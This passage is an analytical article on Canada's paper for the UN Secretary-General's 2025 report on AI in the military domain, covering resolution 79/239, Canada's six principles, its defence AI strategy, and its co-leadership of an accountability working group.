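# Canada's submission to the UN Secretary-General's report on AI in the military domain (A/80/78)

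## What the UN asked for and where Canada's paper was published

*Canada's Views on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* is a two-page paper by the Government of Canada. It is undated and marked "unclassified" in English and French. The government wrote it in response to a call for views that the United Nations sent to all its members in February 2025, and it is publicly available in the online Documents Library of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). In the paper, Canada argues that armed forces can use AI lawfully, and sometimes to the benefit of civilians, as long as humans keep control and states agree on common standards.

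Canada's paper does not appear in document A/80/78, the June 2025 report for which the UN was collecting views. The report reprints the replies of 31 other states. The paper does not mention Canada's defence AI strategy or the international working group on accountability that Canada leads with Portugal, although both existed by then.

### Resolution 79/239

The call for views began in the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The Assembly has adopted several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI, but it did not take up military uses until the session that opened in September 2024. Before then, states had discussed military uses in smaller groups outside the UN, according to UNODA's web page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

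The Netherlands and South Korea led the effort to bring military AI to the General Assembly. Their draft, the resulting resolution and the later report all have the same title. The UN library's entry for the draft, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), lists 22 states as authors on 16 October 2024, including Canada and the United States, and another 43 that joined later as sponsors. On 25 October, a Canadian delegate told the First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the country was "pleased to cosponsor" the text, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada's statement to the First Committee* (2024). The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024. The vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the library's entry for the final version, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024).

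In the first numbered paragraph of its resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), the UN General Assembly affirms that international law "applies to matters governed by it" at every stage of the life cycle of military AI. It names the UN Charter, international human rights law and international humanitarian law. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, obliges forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. The life cycle starts before design, ends with decommissioning, and includes testing, procurement and sale.

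The phrase "matters governed by it" limits the affirmation. States confirmed that existing law still applies when a machine is involved, but they made no new rule and left open what the law requires of any particular system. António Guterres, then Secretary-General, said much the same in his report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). He called the affirmation "an important baseline" but said that important questions about how the law applies had still to be resolved.

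In much of the rest of the resolution, the Assembly encourages states to keep assessing the effects of military AI on peace and security, hold exchanges about its responsible use, and voluntarily share knowledge with developing countries. The preamble lists dangers including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, the spread of the technology to armed groups, and bias in data. It also names a possible benefit, that AI could help forces comply with humanitarian law and protect civilians.

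Paragraphs 7 and 8 set the actual work. In paragraph 7 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to do several things in sequence:

- seek the views of member and observer states on the opportunities and challenges of military AI for international peace and security
- summarise those views and catalogue "existing and emerging normative proposals", meaning the rules and principles that states have suggested
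- submit the result, with the views annexed, to the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025.

Paragraph 8 extended the invitation to international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civil society, scientists and industry. Canada's submission answered a request that Canada had helped to draft.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

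The Assembly attached a restriction to its question. It wanted views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems".

A lethal autonomous weapons system is, roughly, a weapon that picks and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has switched it on. States have never agreed on a definition. In their replies to an earlier UN call for views, published in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), some drew on the ICRC's wording, which describes a weapon designed to "select and engage one or more targets" with no human action after activation. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) emphasizes that these weapons choose targets by processing sensor data, whereas ordinary weapons depend on human input. Since 2014 states have debated these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty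 that restricts particular kinds of arms.

AI in the military domain covers far more than autonomous weapons. The Government of France's *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, its reply to the same call that Canada answered, lists uses including help with planning and command decisions, cyberdefence, logistics and maintenance, intelligence, administration and health. UNODA's own examples include decision support, counter-piracy and border security. A program that sifts drone footage and suggests to an officer which building may be an ammunition store is military AI, but it is not an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense because the officer decides whether to attack. A munition that circles over an area and strikes any vehicle that matches a stored profile would be one. Software that predicts when a truck engine will fail is also military AI, though it has nothing directly to do with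 weapons.

*Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes autonomous weapons as an "important yet narrow field of application" for AI. But in the 2024 replies, one view was that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and several states wanted to exempt certain air and missile defence systems, which run on fixed, predictable algorithms and have been in service for decades.

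The restriction therefore kept the new inquiry from covering what diplomats were already discussing in Geneva, and the Assembly wrote in the preamble that the two discussions should complement each other. Several states did not keep to the restriction and replied in 2025 that any discussion of military AI should include autonomous weapons. The drone footage example shows why they might think so, since an officer with seconds to decide may do little more than approve what the software suggests.

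### The call for views and the report

On 12 February 2025 UNODA sent a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter, to all member and observer states, and wrote separately to the organisations that paragraph 8 covers. UNIDIR prepared a briefing note on the subject to support states. Submissions were due by 11 April. UNODA would reproduce those that arrived on time in the report's annexes, and would post late ones only on its website, in the original language.

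The report is dated 5 June 2025 and has 151 pages. The first fourteen contain the contents list, the summary of states' views and Guterres's conclusions, which end by recommending that states move towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. (The Assembly took a first step in December 2025, when it decided in resolution 80/58 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva.) The remaining pages contain the replies. The table of contents lists replies from 31 states, the European Union and 18 other bodies: the ICRC, an African human rights commission, twelve civil society groups, three research bodies and Microsoft.

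Thirty-one states is a small share of the UN's membership. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, published in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) compare that number with the 73 states that gave views on autonomous weapons in 2024. They infer that states have a stronger capacity to deal with autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. That is plausible after a decade of talks in Geneva, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 73 includes states that only put their names to a joint paper. Two such papers, one from 22 Ibero-American states and another from 14 states, account for much of the difference. Nobody submitted a joint paper of that kind for the 2025 annex, which also had a different timetable.

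| | Autonomous weapons | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 78/241 | 79/239 |
| UNODA's note to states | 1 February 2024 | 12 February 2025 |
| Cut-off for the annex | 25 May 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Days between the two | 114 | 58 |
| Single-state replies in the annex | 43 | 31 |
| Joint replies in the annex | 2 | 0 |
| Canada's reply | in the annex, dated 24 May 2024 | not in the annex |

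Counted on the same basis, replies fell from 43 to 31, and states had about half as long to write the second set. Lack of interest or expertise may explain part of the drop, but the shorter deadline may too. A ministry that needs three months to clear a position paper through its defence, foreign and legal departments would have met the first deadline but missed the second.

### The status of Canada's paper

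Canada does not appear in the table of contents of A/80/78, where Chile follows Austria. The library's catalogue entry for the report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), lists the same 31 states. The annex does include one Canadian reply, from the peace research institute Project Ploughshares, which wrote *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

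Canada is one of many governments with no reply in the annex. Eleven of the 22 states that wrote the draft resolution also have none, including the United States, Brazil, Denmark and Portugal, which leads the accountability working group with Canada. Of all 65 sponsors, 19 have a reply in the annex, so sponsorship was a poor guide to whether a government would answer by April.

Canada's paper probably arrived late, since UNODA's rule is to put late papers on its website, and that is where this one is. This is an inference, because the Documents Library holds every submission, whether or not it was on time. France's reply is in both the library and the annex, as is Canada's paper from the year before, *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Replies in the annex carry a date under the state's name (Argentina's is 10 April 2025, one day before the deadline). Canada's paper is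 not in the annex and has no such date, and no other record of when it was received has been found.

Two other facts support the inference. First, states had a little over sixteen weeks to reply in 2024, and Canada dated its reply one day before the deadline; in 2025 they had a little over eight weeks. Second, other governments were in the same position in 2024. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), a survey by the Stop Killer Robots campaign's Automated Decision Research project, counts 49 replies from individual states, six more than the UN included in its annex. Brazil, Chile and Bosnia and Herzegovina each have their own paper in UNODA's library but no separate reply in the 2024 report.

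The main alternative explanation is a clerical omission. The UN could have fixed one by issuing an addendum, which adds to a document, or a corrigendum, which corrects it. The library's entry for A/80/78 mentions neither, and no addendum has been found. No French text of the paper has been found either, despite its bilingual marking, and no version longer than two pages.

In its submission, Canada refers to resolution 79/239 as adopted and hopes that "future resolutions" will go further, which suggests that it wrote the paper after December 2024 and probably before the next resolution was proposed. By October 2025, Canada was speaking in support of that next resolution, in the Government of Canada's *Statement by Canada* (2025).

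A paper outside the annex probably did not contribute to the report's summary, since UNODA describes the annexed views of states as the ones "upon which the report was based". The drafters could still have read a paper that arrived between 11 April and 5 June. Comparing the texts will not settle whether they used one, because the summary attributes its points to "several States" or to nobody. Both the summary and Canada's paper mention automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine's output too much, but so much other writing on military AI mentions it that the overlap is not evidence of borrowing.

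## What Canada's paper argues

Canada assumes that armed forces will keep adopting AI. Most of its two-page submission is about the conditions under which they should do so, and Canada does not ask states to ban any particular use.

### The two risks

Canada begins by warning of two dangers. A widening gap between those with and without access to AI could deepen global inequality and in turn harm peace and security. The second danger is an "asymmetric AI arms race", in which most states accept limits on military AI and some do not.

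Canada does not explain how such a race would unfold, but the reasoning is familiar from arms control. If nine states agree that a person must review every target that software proposes, and a tenth refuses, the tenth can strike faster. The other nine then have a reason to rush or drop their reviews, and the agreement may collapse even though nearly every state wanted it.

These dangers call for opposite remedies. Sharing technology would narrow the gap, but it could also strengthen the states that reject the limits. Canada would therefore separate commercial from military technology. It wants wider use of commercial AI, protection for sensitive military systems, and internationally agreed standards for responsible use. This separation only works if governments can tell the two apart. In the United Nations report, Guterres warned of a "blurring of lines" between civilian AI and its military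 uses, because the technology is easy to repurpose. For example, a program that counts tractors in satellite images for an agriculture ministry could be retrained to count tanks.

Canada also expects most states to adopt the norms and keep to them. The large majority for resolution 79/239 is some evidence for this, though voting for it committed governments to very little.

### How AI could help forces obey the law

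Canada's main positive claim is that AI can make armed forces better at complying with the law, and can improve their decisions by reducing human error, if designers build responsible standards into it from the start.

The claim is most persuasive where humanitarian law requires information, because attackers can meet their duties to civilians only if they know who is in the target area. An officer who has time to watch only two hours of a day's drone footage may miss the families who return to a building every evening, while software that processes the whole day may detect them. Other states made similar points in their replies, and the United Nations summary adds that AI could help investigate civilian casualties.

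Canada's own examples support the argument less well. They are predicting and responding to fires and floods, mapping food insecurity, reducing civilian casualties in conflict, and predicting where people will flee from war or natural disaster. Only the casualties example concerns the use of force, and Canada does not say what the tool would do. Civilian agencies also work on the other three problems. Success there would show that AI is useful, but it would be poor evidence that AI is safe in an attack. A targeting tool can keep making the same mistake because soldiers may never find out who was inside a building they destroyed, whereas forecasters find out within days whether a flood came.

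The claim is also conditional. Canada writes only of AI's "potential" and acknowledges the problem of unintended bias. If a badly designed tool led to civilian deaths, Canada could reply that the tool's designers had not met the standards. The claim therefore depends heavily on what the standards require.

### The six principles

Canada names six principles: lawfulness, accountability, transparency, reliability, governability and equity. It wants states to apply them throughout an AI system's life cycle, and it calls human control and oversight central to responsible use. It does not define any of these terms.

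NATO, a military alliance that includes Canada, defines a nearly identical set of principles in its 2021 AI strategy. The two lists follow the same order, and three of the names match exactly. Canada's defence AI strategy also includes NATO's principles among the standards the government wants to develop with allies. Canada very probably adapted its list from NATO's, although it does not mention the alliance in its UN paper.

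The table below applies the principles to the invented tool that flags possible ammunition stores in drone footage. Canada wants all six principles applied at every stage, but the table shows only one stage for each. Canada's paper doesn't describe such a tool, but comparable ones exist. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026.

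| Canada, 2025 | NATO, 2021 | Stage | What it could require of the flagging tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Lawfulness | Concept design | Lawyers check the planned use against humanitarian law before engineers build anything |
| Equity | Bias mitigation | Development | Engineers look for gaps in the training footage, such as a region where grain stores resemble bunkers |
| Reliability | Reliability | Testing and evaluation | Testers measure error rates in the conditions where the army will use the tool |
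| Transparency | Explainability and traceability | Deployment | Officers learn which features trigger a flag and can call up the footage behind it |
| Accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Use | A named officer decides on each flag and answers for the decision |
| Governability | Governability | Decommissioning | Commanders can shut the tool down and withdraw it if it behaves in unintended ways |

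Canada's submission covers reliability in a single word, whereas NATO's definition requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within them. The difference matters because a tool's reliability depends on where it is used. Suppose an AI tool searches for ammunition in a town of 1,010 buildings, ten of which hold it. The tool finds nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 50 of the other 1,000, or 5 per cent. It has classified about 95 per cent of the buildings correctly, yet 50 of its 59 flags are wrong. On a military base where half of the buildings hold ammunition, the same error rates would make about 95 per cent of the flags right. An army therefore cannot say whether the tool is reliable until it has specified where it will use it, and Canada's wording does not require it to do so.

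"Equity" is the least clear of Canada's terms. The US Defense Department's 2020 principles include "equitable", which GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* defines as "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". That is close to NATO's bias mitigation. Canada might also mean fairness between countries, given the inequality it describes at the start, but the narrower meaning is more likely in a list of design principles.

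Canada's wording on human control is stronger than NATO's. NATO asks for "clear human responsibility" and "appropriate human-machine interaction", but its principles do not mention human control. However, NATO promises to assess risks or impacts before it deploys AI, and Canada makes no such promise in its UN paper. NATO kept the same six principles when it revised its strategy in 2024.

### Allies and common standards

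Canada says that law and norms may lag behind the technology. It concludes that allies should work together more closely so that they can field effective and compatible systems "at the pace of relevance". It argues that common standards would keep those systems within international norms, spread the costs and protect sensitive capabilities. It also wants civil society, humanitarian organisations, academics and companies to take part in the discussion, because much of the expertise lies outside government.

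Canada does not address the problem that states with no hand in writing the allies' standards have less reason to follow them. Their refusal would bring on the lopsided arms race that Canada fears. Project Ploughshares' *Charting the way forward*, a study of the military AI principles of Canada's allies, recommends a more global process because it would give more countries a stake in the norms. Canada's support for the UN resolution is a step towards such a process, but its paper gives the practical work of setting standards mainly to "allies and partners".

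### The two requests

Canada closes by asking the General Assembly to say more in future resolutions about ethics, automation bias and human operators' overreliance on AI. It also asks that they address the balance between the benefits of sharing technology and the need to keep sensitive capabilities from adversaries.

In resolution 79/239, the General Assembly had already referred to ethical perspectives twice and warned about bias in datasets and algorithms. The resolution does not mention automation bias, which is a different problem because it lies in the operator, or overreliance.

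In the invented example, the officer who reviews the 59 flags is supposed to catch the 50 mistakes. If the first few flags turn out to be right, or time is short, she may stop checking closely, though a human would still formally be in control. The UN summary attributes automation bias to insufficient training. Training would help, but it would not give her more time. According to Klare, many participants in UN talks in June 2026 warned that military AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for informed judgment. Before Canada asked the UN to take up this danger, its defence department and armed forces (DND/CAF) had already cautioned in their own strategy against "inappropriate reliance" on automated decision systems.

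Canada's request about sensitive capabilities would change the balance of the resolution, which calls on states to share knowledge with developing countries voluntarily but has no matching passage on protecting military technology. Canada has an obvious reason to want one, since technology that a state shares freely may reach its enemies. But Canada does not say how to decide which capabilities are sensitive, so a government could use the exception to withhold almost anything.

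### What Canada left out

Canada does not discuss several matters that other governments raised in their replies, or that follow from its own argument:

- **A treaty.** Some states wanted legally binding rules on military AI, and others saw no need for new law at present. Canada takes neither side.
- **A new UN process.** Several states proposed a dedicated forum, such as a working group open to all members. Canada looks ahead only to "future resolutions". In October 2025 the Government of Canada welcomed further discussions and thanked the resolution's leaders for keeping the cost low.
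- **Nuclear command.** Several states insisted that humans keep control of nuclear weapons. Canada has none, although it belongs to an alliance that relies on them.
- **Targeting support.** Canada never mentions software that helps to find or select targets. Its example about civilian casualties comes closest.
- **A measurable commitment.** Canada sets no deadline or error limit, and it does not promise to publish anything.

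Canada's paper is only two pages long, so leaving out a subject does not mean Canada opposes it. The lack of any measurable commitment is harder to explain by length, because one sentence would have been enough. Canada could have promised, for instance, to publish an account of how it tests AI tools before soldiers use them. Project Ploughshares argues that the real test of such principles is how governments behave afterwards. That is hard for outsiders to judge when a government has not said what it will do.

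### Human involvement and the 2024 paper

Canada had explained its view of the human role more fully a year earlier, in the views on lethal autonomous weapons it sent the UN in May 2024 under resolution 78/241. It used the term "human involvement", which it said covers both judgment and control. Canada argued that every weapons system must keep some degree of human involvement and that responsibility must stay with people. In its view, a weapon that could operate without any human control and accountability would break humanitarian law.

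Canada calls a weapon "fully autonomous" when it lacks appropriate human involvement. Such weapons are unlawful under this definition, so the dispute is over what counts as appropriate. Canada does not settle this itself, but proposes that states agree on how much human involvement the law requires and use that standard to distinguish fully autonomous weapons from those in which a human role keeps the use of autonomy lawful.

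Canada's main argument against fully autonomous weapons is about responsibility. The law holds people responsible for the use of force, so investigators must be able to trace a decision back to someone. That becomes hard if people are not involved in part of the weapon's life cycle. This argument is in some tension with the paper's statement that commanders are accountable for all force used under their command, whether by a subordinate or a machine, because someone would then always be accountable for the weapon. The two statements are consistent if Canada means that a commander would remain formally accountable even when nobody could establish who had made the fatal mistake, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

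Armed forces must reasonably anticipate what a weapon will do, so Canada wanted any unpredictability to be "sufficiently low", but it gave no threshold. It also worried that developers might build biases into a weapon, deliberately or not. In consultations on Canada's foreign policy, Indigenous and civil society partners had raised the danger to women and children in conflict zones.

None of this rules out the flagging tool, because an officer decides whether to attack. But Canada says human involvement includes judgment, and an officer who approves flags automatically exercises little of it. On this reading, Canada's 2025 request on automation bias extends its concern about autonomous weapons to software that only gives advice.

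Canada's doubts about a treaty follow from its reading of existing law. If humanitarian law already forbids weapons without appropriate human involvement, a treaty that forbids them again adds little. Canada did not reject the idea, and it listed a binding instrument among the options. But it wrote that it was "unclear at this stage what gaps" a new instrument would fill. It offered to support principles that had broad consensus, and gave four examples:

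- a prohibition on weapons that armed forces cannot use lawfully
- an appropriate level of human involvement
- national policies and doctrine that keep up with new technology
- voluntary exchanges of information about legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful.

However, Canada's own proposal suggests a possible gap. Canada asked states to agree on how much human involvement the law requires, which implies that they had not yet agreed, and a treaty could settle the matter. Canada might answer that states have to agree before they can write a treaty, or that a non-binding agreement would be enough.

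By 2026 it was also clearer what a treaty might contain. The legal scholar Martin (2026), in *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, reports that more than 70 states supported negotiations on a draft known as the "rolling text", which he considers close to Canada's stated positions. He describes Canada's approach as "studied ambiguity" because Canada supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons but has avoided concrete support for negotiating new binding rules. The Government of Canada's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the Geneva talks that November, fits his description because it calls for "meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold humanitarian law but does not ask for a treaty. A year later the negotiators agreed to extend the talks for two more years without committing to firm rules, according to the Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks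 on AI killer robots* (2026).

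## Canada's defence AI strategy and its work on accountability

Canada's submission does not name its defence AI strategy or the accountability working group it took on with Portugal in 2024. Its closest reference is a general remark that "appropriate legislation, policy, strategies, norms, and measures" will enforce Canada's six principles.

The defence AI strategy and the accountability working group both still matter for judging Canada's submission. In the strategy, the government told its forces how to adopt AI, often in more specific terms than it later used at the UN. The working group was meant to turn accountability, one of the six principles, into practices that many armed forces could follow.

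### The 2024 strategy

The Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces released their joint AI strategy on 7 March 2024. They committed to becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030, partly so that Canada could keep operating alongside allies who were adopting AI quickly. The strategy covers office work as well as combat, and lists targeting among the tasks that AI could improve (Department of National Defence, 2024). The absence of targeting from Canada's UN submission therefore does not mean that Canada has no interest in it.

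The department described its existing AI projects as "fragmented" because each command and each branch of the forces was working separately, with no roadmap for bringing the projects together. It also said that data literacy was low. Some members with AI skills said that specialising had held back their careers, and the department acknowledged that this frustration led people to leave or move to the reserves.

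Its two examples were modest. In the first, defence researchers took three years of sensor readings from engines and other machinery on navy ships and trained a neural network to recognise the patterns that came before a breakdown. In early results, it predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75 per cent of the time. It also raised false alarms, but the department did not say how many, so a reader cannot tell how often a warning was right. The second was a chatbot that answered questions about military dress rules. The department had run it only in tests.

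The strategy has five "lines of effort":

- fielding and employing AI, with a new AI centre to coordinate the work
- change management, which includes moving decisions about AI to the lowest appropriate level and tolerating failure in protected test settings
- ethics, safety and trust
- talent and training, including more flexible careers for specialists
- partnerships with allies, universities, companies and other departments.

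Under ethics, safety and trust, the department promised to develop ethics principles, a risk framework and operating practices for the whole life of an AI system. Staff would have to justify and document any decision to let AI assist human judgment, and be able to trace and explain the outcome. The department noted that many organisations write ethics principles but never explain how to apply them, and promised project teams clear steps to follow.

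The strategy's clearest rule is that applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop", which usually means a person has to approve an action before the system takes it. This is stricter than the UN paper, in which Canada asks for "human control and oversight" without saying when a person must decide. Bill Blair, then defence minister, also used looser wording at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, saying that humans would "always remain at the forefront of significant decisions", according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station.

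Two parts of the strategy could make accountability harder. The department wants a "no-blame approach" to early failures, which makes sense for tests but would be a poor rule for a strike that kills civilians. The department also warned that some military uses of AI may fall outside the government's general policies on automated decisions, and that this gap would widen. Where no rule exists, the heads of the department's main branches must write guidance together, so much depends on internal documents that the public may never see.

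### What the department had delivered by late 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from the Department of National Defence's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026), a 5 June article for its staff. In the table below, "no public evidence" means the department does not mention the item in that article. The item may still exist, since the department keeps many of its AI resources on an internal site.

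| Promise in 2024 | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI centre | Met | The department set it up in the summer of 2024 |
| Tools and guidance for project teams | Partly met | The centre is still developing playbooks, case studies and other guidance, and shares them internally |
| Governance and coordination | Partly met | The centre has an inventory of AI projects, but the department does not explain who approves them |
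| Ethics principles and a risk framework | Partly met | The department mentions "responsible AI frameworks" but no set of ethics principles |
| Training | Partly met | The centre runs AI literacy work and an annual conference, but the department gives no number of people trained |
| A baseline assessment, with indicators of progress | No public evidence | |
| An implementation plan with timelines and milestones | No public evidence | |
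| Regular progress reports | No public evidence | |

The centre is the only promise that an outsider can say has been fully kept. It also addresses the department's main criticism of itself, because an inventory lets one command see whether another has already built the tool it needs.

The department never defined "AI-enabled" in measurable terms, and the baseline that the assessment was supposed to establish is missing. Without it, the department could declare success in 2030 regardless of what it had achieved.

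A reorganisation may have delayed the implementation plan. The strategy assigned the plan to the Digital Transformation Office, but a new Digital Services Group soon took over the office's work, according to the Department of National Defence's *Overview of Level 1 Organizational Mandates and Priorities*. The new group's head started on 1 May 2024, less than two months after the strategy came out.

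In June 2026, the department still described the centre as the body that carries out the 2024 strategy, and it mentioned no review or replacement. Some of its AI work remained in research. *The future is now at DRDC* (2026), a Department of National Defence article about its research agency, describes projects on battlefield trauma care, telling concussion from post-traumatic stress, and tracking ships, but does not say that troops are using any of them.

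### The Political Declaration

Twelve days after releasing the strategy, Canada took on an international role at the first full meeting of states that had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The Declaration, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023, is not legally binding. It lists ten measures that states "should" take, lettered A to J, and six commitments about following them up.

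The meeting took place on 19 and 20 March 2024 in College Park, Maryland, according to GovConExec, a news site for government contractors. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries. Fourteen of those countries had not endorsed the Declaration and attended as observers. Participants set up three working groups to study how states could put the measures into practice, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*.

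| Group | Leaders | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses (H), rigorous testing (I), and safeguards such as the ability to switch a system off (J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care by personnel (E), transparent and auditable methods, data and documentation (F), and training (G) |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews (B), supervision by senior officials (C), and steps to reduce unintended bias (D) |

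Measure A, which asks armed forces to adopt principles like these in the first place, applies to the work of all three groups.

Canada and Portugal's share concerns people more than machines. Under measure G, anyone who uses or approves a military AI system should understand its limits well enough to judge when to rely on it, and should have training that reduces automation bias. Canada was therefore already dealing with automation bias when it asked the UN in 2025 to pay more attention to it. Its paper could have offered the group's work as a starting point, but does not.

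Measure F provides for transparency only to defence personnel, who should be able to understand and audit a system. It gives the public no such access. However, states endorsing the Declaration also undertook to "release appropriate information" about how they carry out its measures, which goes further than what Canada committed to in its UN submission.

"Appropriate care" is the hardest part of measure E to define. The phrase also appears in US military policy, but it has no fixed meaning in the law of armed conflict. It differs from "meaningful human control", the standard that many other governments and campaigners use. American officials prefer "appropriate human judgment", because a person can have full control of a weapon and still use it badly. The Declaration contains neither term.

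### Leah West's argument

Leah West, a Canadian professor of national security law and former army officer, proposes a meaning for the phrase in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (2024). She wrote the paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, to support Canada's leadership of the group. The Department of National Defence paid for part of it, but the opinions are West's own.

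West takes appropriate care to mean that commanders and operators make conscious decisions about a system in a particular setting. They must draw on their training, their knowledge of the target and its surroundings, and the law. She thinks the group should work out what that requires in practice and leave aside the older debate about whether armed forces can use AI lawfully at all.

She argues that they can, because some battlefields, such as the open sea, may contain no civilians, and engineers can program a system to treat doubtful cases as civilian. In her view, the law forbids a commander to rely on a system that is worse than the available people at telling soldiers from civilians or at estimating civilian harm, but the duty to take precautions requires the state to use a system that is better than they are where feasible.

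West also rejects the claim that AI creates an "accountability gap". Critics argue that so many people design, test and operate an autonomous weapon that investigators may find nobody to blame when it kills civilians. West replies that many people have a hand in every modern weapon, and that the law has never guaranteed a conviction for every civilian death. What matters to her is whether AI reduces the existing ability to hold commanders and states liable. She would ask three things about the commander:

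- Did she reasonably understand how the system works?
- Did she authorise it for its intended use and in line with the law?
- Did she meet her duties as a commander if it malfunctioned or someone misused it?

In the earlier example, a tool's flags for ammunition stores were nearly all correct on a military base but mostly wrong in a town. If testers had tried the tool only on the base, and a commander then relied on its flags to order strikes in the town, she would fail the second question and probably the first. If the strikes amounted to a war crime, West's approach would make her liable for it.

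The argument is weaker when nobody has done anything wrong. West separates hardware malfunctions from "errors", which are software failures that no one could have foreseen. She accepts that errors are more likely with AI than with other software, and that no individual is criminally liable for them. By her own test, then, AI could reduce the ability to hold commanders liable, because there could be more unlawful strikes for which no one is guilty.

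West argues that the state would still be responsible. It would have to stop using the system, guarantee that the failure will not recur, and pay reparations. This is a real form of accountability, but in her account the injured state invokes it, so victims would depend on a government to act for them. Whether this leaves a gap in accountability depends on whether a payment by a state can replace the punishment of a person. Canada insisted in its 2024 paper on autonomous weapons that responsibility stay with people, which suggests that it would want more than a payment.

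West's practical advice does not depend on settling that dispute. She recommends that the group concentrate on three things:

- **Predictability.** Units should test systems regularly, monitor them in use, review their performance after operations, and be able to override them or shut them down.
- **Training.** Soldiers should practise with a system under realistic stress and learn to resist automation bias.
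- **Discipline.** Units should investigate and punish misuse of AI, including breaches of their own rules that are not war crimes.

This would give Canada's paper some of the detail it lacks. However, West also argues that accountability does not depend on where a human stands in the "loop", and advises the group not to dwell on how much human involvement every use of AI requires. That argument is hard to reconcile with Canada's strategy, which already requires a human in the loop whenever lethal force is involved. Canada could accept her practical advice and keep its stricter rule, but it would then need a reason for the rule other than accountability.

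### What became of the working group

The three groups were supposed to work for about a year and report back to a second full meeting in 2025. No report or guidelines from the accountability group have been found, nor has any public record of the second meeting. In their survey of military AI diplomacy in 2025, Bruun and colleagues mention the Declaration only as one of the initiatives listed in the Secretary-General's report, and describe no activity by its working groups.

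The change of US administration in January 2025 is one possible explanation. The United States launched the Declaration and hosted the first meeting, but it has since voted against the UN's second resolution on military AI and stayed out of a 2026 summit declaration, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports. However, no announcement has surfaced that the groups have closed. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a recording of an event promoting the Declaration, refers to exchanges between experts and help for less experienced states. The recording has no visible date, so it is not evidence that this work continued or stopped after 2024.

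The groups may also have met without announcing it. A senior US official told Breaking Defense in 2024 that the process was valuable because governments could talk privately. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that the accountability group stopped meeting, but better evidence that Canada and Portugal have not produced guidance that other armed forces can openly use, which was the purpose of the work.

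### Canada's diplomatic record

Branka Marijan, a senior researcher at Project Ploughshares, told a parliamentary committee that, on autonomous weapons, Canada had "sat on the sidelines" and had not "really contributed much", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. She was less critical of Canada's record on responsible military AI more broadly, saying that the country could play a much larger role and even lead. She blamed a lack of resources and capacity at both the foreign ministry and the defence department.

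Marijan probably spoke after 1 October 2024, because Project Ploughshares' *Defence Policy Update* lists an appearance before the House of Commons defence committee on that date as postponed. If that was the same appearance, Canada had already been co-leading the accountability group for more than six months when she spoke. Co-leading the group is close to what she asked for on military AI, but it does little to address her complaint about autonomous weapons.

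Canada's record in Geneva is a better test of that complaint. In 2022, Canada and the United States submitted a joint paper on principles and good practices, which West cites. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in the previous edition of the Stockholm institute's yearbook, list two more joint papers that predate Marijan's testimony. Canada proposed draft rules with Australia, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States in March 2023, and submitted a paper on bias with Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama in March 2024.

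Canada did take part, so "on the sidelines" is too strong if it means that Canada did not. Marijan's broader point is harder to dismiss, because readers cannot tell from joint papers how much of the work each government did. Canada's partners also disagreed about new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The United States opposed them, while Costa Rica and Mexico were among the states pushing for them, and Canada could sign papers with both sides without choosing between them.

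## Where other states and critics disagree with Canada

Canada wants states to agree on common standards for military AI but does not say in its submission whether they should be legally binding. Some governments and campaigners think voluntary standards are too weak to restrain armies at war. Russia sees no need for new restrictions.

### Binding rules or no new rules

Project Ploughshares, which answered the same call as Canada, urged governments in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2025) to move "from aspirational principles to concrete, enforceable frameworks". It argued that rivalry between states makes them more likely to use AI in complex settings for which it is not suited. Canada's six principles are aspirational in this sense because Canada has not defined them, so nobody can enforce them.

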